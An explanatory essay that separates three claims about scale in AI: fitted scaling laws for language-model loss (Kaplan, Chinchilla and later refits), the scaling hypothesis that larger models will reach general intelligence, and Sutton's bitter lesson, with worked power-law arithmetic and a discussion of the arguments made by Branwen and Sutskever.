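# Scaling laws, the scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson: three claims about scale and the evidence for each

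## Three claims about scale

In artificial intelligence, "scale" means the amount of computation developers use to build a system, the amount of data they train it on, and the size of the model. Three claims concern what happens as these quantities grow. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's prediction error to computation, data or model size. The *scaling hypothesis* is the prediction that enlarging simple, general learning systems will lead to general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. The *bitter lesson* is the advice, based on a reading of history, that researchers should build general methods that keep improving with more computation instead of putting their own knowledge of a subject into the system.

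People often run these together. Here is an invented but fairly typical version of the argument:

> The curves are still straight, brute force has always won, so bigger models will reach general intelligence.

"The curves are still straight" is a claim about scaling laws, which plot as straight lines on logarithmic axes. "Brute force has always won" is a rough version of the bitter lesson. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the more careful claim that general methods, chiefly search and learning, win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. "Bigger models will reach general intelligence" is the scaling hypothesis, which does not follow from the other two claims alone. Someone could accept both and still ask why lower prediction error should lead to general intelligence, or why the history of chess programs should predict what happens with language models. Each step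 needs an assumption that neither the curves nor the history supplies.

Real texts shift between the claims less obviously. Econlib's blog post *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises Sutton as warning that breakthroughs come from scaling computation, then in the next sentence defines scaling as training larger models on more data with more compute. Sutton's subject was broader. One of his examples is the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 by massive search, and he notes that learning played little part in it.

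### What would count as evidence

A scaling law is the easiest of these claims to test. Researchers fit a curve to small training runs, extend it, then do a much larger run to check whether the result falls on the curve. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They took a trend that OpenAI researchers had published a few months earlier, extended it by two orders of magnitude, and found at most a slight departure from it. If the error had levelled off early, the law would have failed for that range.

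Such a test doesn't require a theory of why the curve has its shape, and there isn't a good one yet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares scaling laws to Kepler's, Boyle's and Hooke's laws, which scientists found as regularities in their measurements and explained only later. According to the paper, scaling laws still lack an explanation, and no framework can reliably predict how steep a curve will be before someone measures it. In practice, any prediction past the largest run is an extrapolation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

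A forecast can be scored fairly only after the outcome is known, and only if someone wrote down beforehand which outcome would count. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask advocates of scaling to name the abilities they expect before the larger model exists, because "larger models may do new things" is compatible with almost any result. They also observe that advocates "often mean two distinct claims". They call the claim about error curves the weak scaling hypothesis and the claim about what models can do the strong one. Their weak hypothesis is a scaling law under another name. Other writers use "weak" and "strong" differently, so the terms are unclear unless the author is named.

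Testing advice that rests on history requires comparing research programmes. Ideally, the comparison would follow groups that relied on general methods and groups that built in knowledge of their subject, with similar money and talent, over many years. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" but claims that it later plateaus and hinders progress, so a comparison that ended after a year or two would favour the groups he expects to lose. The comparison would also have to include general methods that received plenty of computation and failed, since a list of only successes can support nearly any advice.

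Because the claims differ in type, evidence against one may not count against another. If the next large language model's loss were well above the fitted curve, that would be direct evidence against the scaling law, but it would not change the record of computer chess and speech recognition that supports the bitter lesson.

### How developers train a language model

Most of the argument about scale concerns language models, so the basic vocabulary comes from them. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study whose trend GPT-3 later extended, used a list of 50,257 tokens, and its text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word.

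A language model is a very large arithmetic function that turns text into probabilities for the next token. Its adjustable numbers, the *parameters*, start at random values. During training, the model receives some text, say "the cat jumped on the", and produces its probabilities for what follows. The training program compares these with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would get a higher probability. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each next token.

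The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which information theorists call surprise. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and complete certainty in the right answer gives zero. Researchers average this over many tokens. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

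The score has to come from text the model has not trained on; otherwise the model could score well by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this purpose.

Some loss, called the *irreducible loss*, remains however large the model is. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, no model can get below 1 bit per toss, and human writing is partly unpredictable in the same way.

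*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. There is a simple estimate for it. In producing a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the correction afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. GPT-3 is an old model by now, but OpenAI published its figures, which makes it a convenient example. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need just under ten years.

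Everything so far concerns *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about text and is good at continuing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a second stage, post-training, in which developers refine the base model, partly with further examples and partly with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the answer earns a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

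According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and computation in pretraining. "Scaling" can now refer to any of these, but the curves of Kaplan and colleagues describe only the loss on next-token prediction in pretraining.

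### What a power law looks like

Those curves are *power laws*, relations of the form

y = a · x^(−b)

where b, the *exponent*, sets how fast y falls as x grows. The defining property is that multiplying x by a given factor always shrinks y by the same proportion, wherever one starts. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for the relation between loss and the number of parameters, given ample data. Under their formula, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Worked out for four model sizes, it gives these values:

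| Parameters | Loss (nats per token) | Logarithm of parameters (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 6 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 7 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 8 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 | 0.376 |

When loss is plotted against parameter count on linear axes, these points form a curve that falls steeply and then runs almost flat, so progress appears to be stalling. The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 0.65 nats, the next by 0.54 and the one after that by 0.45, although each step adds ten times as many parameters as the one before.

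Logarithmic axes space the numbers by multiplication, so that the distance from 1 million to 10 million equals the distance from 100 million to 1 billion. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula shows what this does:

log y = log a − b · log x

This equation describes a straight line with slope −b. In the last column of the table, the logarithm of the loss drops by 0.076 at every step, which equals the exponent.

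Both graphs show the same numbers, so "the curves are still straight" and "the returns are diminishing" can both be true. The exponent is so small that halving the loss through model size alone would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

The straight line also has to end somewhere. If it went on for ever the loss would approach zero, which the unpredictable part of language rules out, and Kaplan and colleagues said themselves that their trends must eventually level off. Many researchers therefore add the irreducible loss to the formula as a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a scaling law in this way:

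L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, α is the exponent, and C can stand for compute, data or model size. Only the part of the loss above the floor follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss bends as it approaches L∞, even when the law holds perfectly. So whether a curve "is still straight" depends on the range of C in the graph and on whether the plotted loss includes the floor.

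### Two and a half years

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu's research lab reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error fell as a power law as training data grew. They had trained models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of data and found the pattern in all four fields, with different exponents. They presented it as a measurement that existing theory could not explain.

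Sutton posted his essay, about a page and a half of history and advice with no fitted curves, on 13 March 2019. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues followed in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May. On 28 May 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen published *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen 2020), a long response to GPT-3. It put the forecast in the form that many people now know: intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a sufficient scale.

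The claims merged partly because they appeared close together in time and partly because the people and texts overlapped. The Kaplan paper's ten authors all signed the GPT-3 paper too, so the group that measured the curve went on to help build the model that made larger models look so promising. Branwen reproduced the curves from both papers while arguing for the forecast, and summed up the benefits of size with the line "The bitter lesson is the harder and bigger, the better," which borrows Sutton's phrase to make a point about large neural networks. A newcomer in the summer of 2020 could find the measurement, the forecast and the name of the advice in one essay, as parts of a single story.

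## Scaling laws: what has been measured

Researchers measure scaling laws by fitting curves to the results of small training runs and checking them against larger runs. They choose one kind of model and one body of text, then train a series of small models, each a few times larger than the last. For every run they record the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the final loss. They then pick a formula with a few adjustable constants and use an optimisation program to search for the constants that bring it closest to the recorded losses. They can use the fitted formula to predict the loss of a much larger model from its size.

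Developers measure scaling laws mainly because training large models is expensive. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance, using runs that cost a small fraction as much.

### From Baidu's subsets to Chinchilla

Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data by cutting each training set into subsets, starting at about a thousandth of the whole and roughly doubling each time. They then looked for the model size that did best on each subset. The project used about fifty years of graphics-processor time. The exponents differed a great deal between fields, from about 0.07 for predicting words to about 0.3 for recognising speech. Halving the error takes ten times as much data with the speech exponent and nearly forty thousand times as much with the word exponent. Most earlier theory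 had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so real systems were improving more slowly than predicted.

The same paper sketches the whole curve, of which the straight line is only the middle part. With very little data, a model can do no better than guess. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category performed at chance. With more data, error follows a power law until it reaches a floor, which the group had observed only on toy problems. When their language models began to drift above the line at larger data sizes, the group attributed the drift to poor training settings, and better settings usually closed much of the gap. They were probably right, but this kind of explanation makes a scaling law harder to refute, because anyone can blame a disappointing run on poor tuning.

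Kaplan and colleagues varied model size and data separately and also estimated the effect of compute. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell along with loss on the web pages used for training, and the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

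Developers paid most attention to the paper's advice on dividing up compute. Given ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much text. The text can grow more slowly than the model because the exponent for data is larger, so a smaller increase in text gives the same improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice looks like a contradiction, since doubling the text helps more than doubling the parameters. OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3, and for the next two years most large models trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size.

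The advice was badly wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the error to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Training programs normally lower it gradually towards the planned end of the run. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its models and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model halfway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were and biased the fitted trend towards larger models.

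The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models and estimated the best use of compute in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied model size within each, training larger models on fewer tokens. Plotting loss against model size for each budget gives a valley-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. The group found with all three methods that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases.

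Hoffmann's group then tested their analysis against Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large test collection. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, and its larger training set was more likely to include some of the test passages, so these differences may explain part of its advantage. A smaller experiment removed the optimiser difference. With the same compute and settings, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the best size according to the new analysis, did better than one with 4.7 billion, the best size according to the OpenAI formula.

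| | Hestness and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 |
| What they varied | Data, with the best model size for each amount | Parameters, data and compute | Parameters and data together |
| Range for language | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters; 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 70 million to 16 billion parameters; 5 to 500 billion tokens |
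| Exponents for language | 0.066 for data (word models) | 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data, 0.050 for compute | 0.34 for parameters, 0.28 for data |
| Floor in the formula | No | No | Yes |

The exponents in the last column describe only how fast the part of the loss above the floor shrinks, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, even though they look several times steeper.

### Two formulas that disagree about the far end

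For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, OpenAI fitted a formula without a floor:

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second, and GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Another OpenAI paper, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, lists the same curve as (C / 3.47×10⁸)^(−0.048). Extending it past GPT-3 gives these values:

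| Training compute | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 |

Every tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 10%. Halving it would take nearly two million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had a reason to doubt that their formulas would hold at much larger scales. Beyond a certain point, their compute formula predicted a lower loss than their data formula allowed, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly with compute. The two curves crossed at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats, though they warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. In January 2020 they described it as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, published four months later, used more than a third of that compute. The contradiction eases if text grows with the square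 root of compute, as the Chinchilla results suggest, because the losses predicted by the two formulas then fall at nearly the same rate. However, the formulas still have no minimum loss above zero, so they predict that loss can keep falling towards zero.

Henighan and colleagues saw such a floor in models trained on images, video and mathematics problems, where the total loss visibly bent away from a straight line. They interpreted the floor as the entropy of the data, meaning the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would face. The rest of the loss, the *reducible loss*, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a large enough model of the same type, with unlimited data, could match the true probabilities exactly. If it couldn't, the fitted floor would also include a limitation of the model. For language, even GPT-3's results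 bent too little for a meaningful estimate of the floor.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one anyway, using more runs and a formula that keeps the sources of error apart:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The middle term is the loss due to having only N parameters, and the last is the loss due to training on only D tokens. Neither can make up for the other. When the model is too small for its data, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence*, "more data mostly repeats a lesson the model cannot fully represent." The formula gives these results for the two DeepMind models and for a hypothetical larger one:

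| | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

By this formula, Gopher's shortage of text raised its loss about five times as much as its shortage of parameters did (first row).

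The last row uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, since both factors grow tenfold. If the loss fell from 1.94 as a pure power law with OpenAI's exponent of 0.048, a hundredfold increase in compute would bring it to about 1.55. Under Hoffmann's formula, no model could reach that loss, however large, because it is below the formula's floor. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute under the pure power law, and would be impossible under Hoffmann's formula.

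How can both formulas fit real measurements? Part of the answer is that a curve with a floor looks like a pure power law over a limited range. Take Hoffmann's formula with 20 tokens for every parameter. Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the total loss falls as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.065 would. Over the next tenfold step the matching exponent is 0.041, and between 10 and 100 billion parameters it is 0.024. A straight line through the first two steps would have a slope of about 0.05, close to what OpenAI found with models mostly in or below that range. So small runs can support both formulas while saying little about which one holds for very large models. (Losses from different groups aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the text and on how the tokeniser splits it. The comparison above takes only the exponent from OpenAI.)

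### How much the constants depend on the fit

The floor of 1.69 is estimated from the fit rather than measured, so it changes when the fit changes. Nobody has trained a model with a loss anywhere near it.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in the formula from Hoffmann's paper. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered part of it from a chart in that paper, which showed each training run as a dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They extracted 245 dots from the image file, converted the colours to losses to within about 0.01, and fitted the formula again. The published constants didn't fit the points well.

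Rounding explained most of the mismatch. The paper had printed the data exponent as 0.28, but the calculation gave 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for 100 billion tokens. The rest of the mismatch arose because the optimisation program stopped before it reached the best constants, owing to the way the team had scaled the errors it was minimising. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper reported such a narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

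| | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss for ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants predict losses for Chinchilla itself that differ by less than 0.04 nats. Their floors differ by 0.13 nats, and the new floor is slightly above the loss that the old constants predicted for a model ten times larger. The new floor also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues had left out five unusual runs that used very little text for their model size, and when they put these back, the floor rose to 1.89.

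The refit supported the practical advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself, whereas the published constants had implied about 70. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, however, the refit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a much wider range than a developer planning such a run would want.

Chinchilla is one of the better documented scaling studies. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 reported a fitted power law. Only 19 provided the analysis code, and only 17 provided the scores or saved models needed to repeat the fit. Most papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50, and one used as few as four. Only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the data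 a scaling law stays accurate.

Seemingly minor choices can change the result. Researchers have to decide whether to count the parameters in the token tables, which points in a training run to take losses from, and how to lower the learning rate. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues that reproduced both the OpenAI and the DeepMind recommendations by changing a few such settings. This is good evidence about the source of the disagreement, though the study used only 16 training runs. It also means that an exponent depends on the training procedure as well as the type of model.

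### What the formula holds fixed and what it leaves out

Hoffmann's formula has only two inputs, N and D, so its predictions assume that everything else stays as it was in the original runs. The extra tokens must be new text of the same kind, because the group trained on less than one full pass through its data and didn't test repetition. The model must belong to the same family. The learning rate and other settings must suit the new size, which takes work because the best settings change as models grow. The hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters would need 14 trillion tokens of comparable text, and the formula's prediction of its loss assumes that this much text is available.

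The formula has no term for ability either. It predicts a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, but a reader can't work out from that number whether the model can prove a theorem or book a flight. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, where the particular inventions behind the growth can't be identified from the smooth overall trend. Whether loss can predict performance on tasks is a separate question with its own evidence.

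A scaling law relates loss to operations, not to dates or prices, so a claim about what models will do by 2030 also needs a forecast of how many operations developers will buy by then. That number depends on chips, electricity and investors. A more efficient training method can also lower the loss for the same number of operations, in which case the old constants no longer apply.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the curves that encouraged companies to build ever larger models also show very poor returns to scale. In the GPT-3 formula, the loss falls reliably as compute increases, but each further 10% cut multiplies the compute needed by about nine, so three such cuts in a row need more than 700 times as much.

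Ord's arithmetic is sound for that formula, but the returns look far less discouraging if one measures loss from the floor rather than from zero. By Hoffmann's published constants, Chinchilla is 0.25 nats above the floor and the model with a hundred times its compute is 0.12 nats above it. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the reducible loss, while halving the total loss takes a two-millionfold increase. Henighan and colleagues argued that the last small part of the reducible loss may carry a lot of meaning. If they are right, a tiny reduction in loss could be very useful. The curve alone isn't enough to settle this, because it doesn't show how usefulness depends on loss. It does support Ord's narrower point that steady improvement along such a curve requires compute to grow exponentially.

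### Is it a law?

Kaplan and colleagues compared scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Simon and colleagues later compared them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, but cautioned that the regularity holds only within one family of architectures and that most large-scale statistics of neural networks follow no simple law.

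There is a good case for comparing scaling laws to physical laws. GPT-3 stayed close to a trend that its developers had extended a hundredfold, and few regularities in computer science have passed a test like that. The pattern has also continued to appear in later work. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used ordinary language models as a baseline for a newer type and again found approximate power laws over the budgets it covered, using a fit with no floor. A regularity can have limits and still be called a law, as Boyle's law is even though it fails for dense gases.

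Physicists know roughly when a gas will stop obeying Boyle's law and can calculate a correction, but Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without a theory it was difficult to say when to trust their fits. Kepler's third law has the same exponent for every planet, whereas researchers have to measure the exponent of a scaling law afresh for each kind of data and model. Hooke's law, which says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, may be the most similar to a scaling law. Engineers have to measure the stiffness of each spring, and the rule fails if they pull too hard, although the exponent is one for every spring.

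Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.7 for language, images, video and mathematics, and they called the exponents nearly universal. Less than two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.5 for language, and about the same on two further datasets, one of web pages and one of code. They didn't repeat the image and video experiments, so the earlier figure may still be right for those. But the agreement Henighan and colleagues found was weaker evidence of universality than it seemed, because one group had produced all the figures with similar training methods.

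Curves that change slope are a more direct challenge. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a formula of several power-law segments joined by smooth bends, and fitted it to results from vision, language and other fields. Bends had appeared in earlier data too. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump where the best models went from one layer to two, and left the one-layer models out of their fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend in the best model size curved slightly, so that fitting the smallest third of their points gave a different line from fitting the largest third, and they left this for future work.

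A formula with bends describes such data better, but each bend adds three constants, and a flexible enough curve will fit almost anything smooth. A larger problem is that no fitting method can find a bend beyond the largest run, because it leaves no trace in the data. Using a single power law means assuming that there are no more bends. So far that assumption has held fairly well for language-model loss over a few orders of magnitude at a time. That record makes "law" a reasonable name, but it doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue through the next thousandfold increase.

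### Reinforcement learning has different curves

All these measurements concern pretraining. Much less is public about reinforcement learning. The most systematic study so far is probably *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They plotted compute against the share of held-out problems that the model solved, and the points followed an S-shaped curve:

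R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, and R₀ is its value before reinforcement learning begins. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, suppose that a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and B equals 1. It solves 40% at C_mid, about 56% with ten times that compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times. The gains shrink as the model approaches its ceiling.

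The study found that some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, while many popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. This matters to developers because a recipe that leads early on may have the lower ceiling. When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, the curve predicted the second half well, though this covers only a doubling of compute, while the GPT-3 test covered a factor of a hundred.

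A test score also measures something different from loss. Loss gives partial credit on every token, so assigning the right token a probability of 20% is better than assigning it 10%. A test score counts whole answers as right or wrong and can't go above 100%. It also depends on the choice of problems, so replacing easy problems with hard ones changes the entire curve even though the model is the same. The ceiling in the S-curve therefore depends on the starting model, the recipe and the set of problems, while the floor in a pretraining law is meant to reflect the unpredictability of the text.

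The survey by Li and colleagues includes reinforcement learning studies that use other measures. Some track Elo ratings, which estimate a player's chance of beating a given opponent, and others track scores from a second model trained to judge answers. Each of these measures may rise smoothly with compute, but the exponent for one can't be used for another. Similarly, a hundredfold extrapolation that worked for pretraining loss is no evidence that the same extrapolation would work for exam scores after reinforcement learning.

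## The scaling hypothesis: the forecast and the argument for it

The scaling hypothesis predicts that a learning method that already works will become more capable as developers enlarge it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen makes this conditional on a suitable network design, one that handles many kinds of problem in much the same way, as the brain seems to. Branwen argues that as developers train larger and larger versions of such a network, "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. On this view, a powerful network is a weak one made bigger, much as a human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain.

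If this is right, nobody has to design a separate part of the system for logic or for understanding people. The network acquires these abilities in training because they improve its score. They do so only if the data are varied enough, so "scale" here includes the variety of the data as well as the number of parameters.

Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. He had expected the gains from size to be fading by 100 billion parameters, but they weren't. He was most impressed that GPT-3 could often do an unfamiliar task correctly after being shown a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters. OpenAI had not built in this ability.

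Branwen's explanation is that "neural nets are lazy". Training finds the easiest pattern that lowers the loss, and often that means memorising. A network trained on a few thousand addition sums, for example, can store the answers. But there are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and a table of all their sums would take up far more of the network than a general procedure for adding. With enough sums in the data and enough room in the network, training finds the procedure instead. Branwen points to a similar pattern in video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. This is a reason to expect general skills at some size, but it doesn't give a way to predict that size.

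*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, had already suggested how ordinary text could teach a model to do tasks. Web pages contain accidental demonstrations, such as an English article that quotes a Canadian politician in French and then translates the quotation. Predicting the translation gives the model practice at translating. A more formal argument is that when questions and answers are written out as text, the loss on the answers is part of the loss on the whole text, so a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also predict the answers as well as possible.

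The paper adds that training may not get anywhere near that ideal, and GPT-2 didn't. It scored 11.5 at translating French into English, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. But the team had filtered nearly all the French pages out of the training data, so any success was a surprise. GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

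### From letters to reasoning

Branwen calls the main argument for the hypothesis the *pretraining thesis*. He follows a model through training and considers what it still has to learn at each level of loss. He measures the loss in bits per character instead of per token. His figures are rough because he based them on watching small networks that predicted text one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
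|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 256 values of a byte are equally likely | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | a little under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| For comparison, a person predicting the same kind of text | about 0.7 |

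The model learns these things roughly in order of how often they help. Letter frequencies help with every character, so the model picks them up almost at once. A particular word may not appear even once in a dozen samples, so vocabulary takes longer. Next the model learns that "Washington" is likely to appear near "Jefferson", and only later that Jefferson was president after Washington.

By this stage a serious mistake barely affects the loss. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose one model understands pronouns and predicts "she" with certainty, while another gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each. This adds 1 bit to the second model's total loss on the sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character over 73 characters. Branwen rounds this up to "barely <0.02 bits". Any human reader would notice the mistake, but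 fixing it reduces the loss by less than a hundredth as much as learning the letter frequencies did.

Other mistakes add even less to the loss. If a model's story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, the model has made an error about a fact that matters only once in a long passage. One bit of error in every 10,000 characters, or about 140 sentences like the Janelle one, adds 0.0001 to the loss.

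According to the thesis, the gap between a good model and a person consists of mistakes such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, writing an essay that never reaches its conclusion, or failing to follow a dinner party at which a dozen guests are plotting against each other. To eliminate all such mistakes, a model would need facts, a grasp of cause and effect, and some idea of what other people know and want. A model that predicted text as well as people do must therefore have learned these things. The idea is older than GPT-3. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper by Collobert and colleagues, who asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separated people from simple models that counted letter sequences.

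I am persuaded by Branwen's account of what a model learns first, but a low average loss is not enough to support his conclusion. He imagines a model that does as well as a person on "every string", but the loss is an average over all strings. A model with a superhuman memory for names, dates and quotations could match a person's average while reasoning much worse. Branwen comes close to this point in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), where he notes that facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning rarely helps to predict the next token. He expects a model to memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning.

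### Predicting text by modelling its source

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter version of the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it, he said. People produce most text, and their thoughts, feelings and ideas affect what they write. A good enough predictor would have to work these out from the text.

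Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this belief the *compression hypothesis*. To predict text it has never seen, a model needs a summary of its training data that is much more compact than a list of examples, and researchers expect the best summary to be something like a simulation of whatever produced the data. In one study that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite as evidence, a network trained on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

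They also identify a weak step in the argument, where researchers take the "simplest" model to mean the one "most like a simulation of the world". Learning theory does connect good predictions on new data with "simple" models, but it uses a technical measure of simplicity, and the mathematics doesn't justify that reading. Even the number of parameters is a poor guide to simplicity in the technical sense. For example, the family of curves sin(ωx) has a single parameter, ω, but is infinitely complex by the usual measure.

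Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict people could ever do more than match them. Sutskever thought it could, because someone could ask the model what a person with far greater insight would do, and the model might extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people. This goes well beyond the claim about prediction, which can be tested on held-out text by existing writers. There is no text by the imagined person to check the extrapolation against. Sutskever expected learning by prediction to go "really, really far", but he thought general intelligence would probably take a different form, combining several older ideas.

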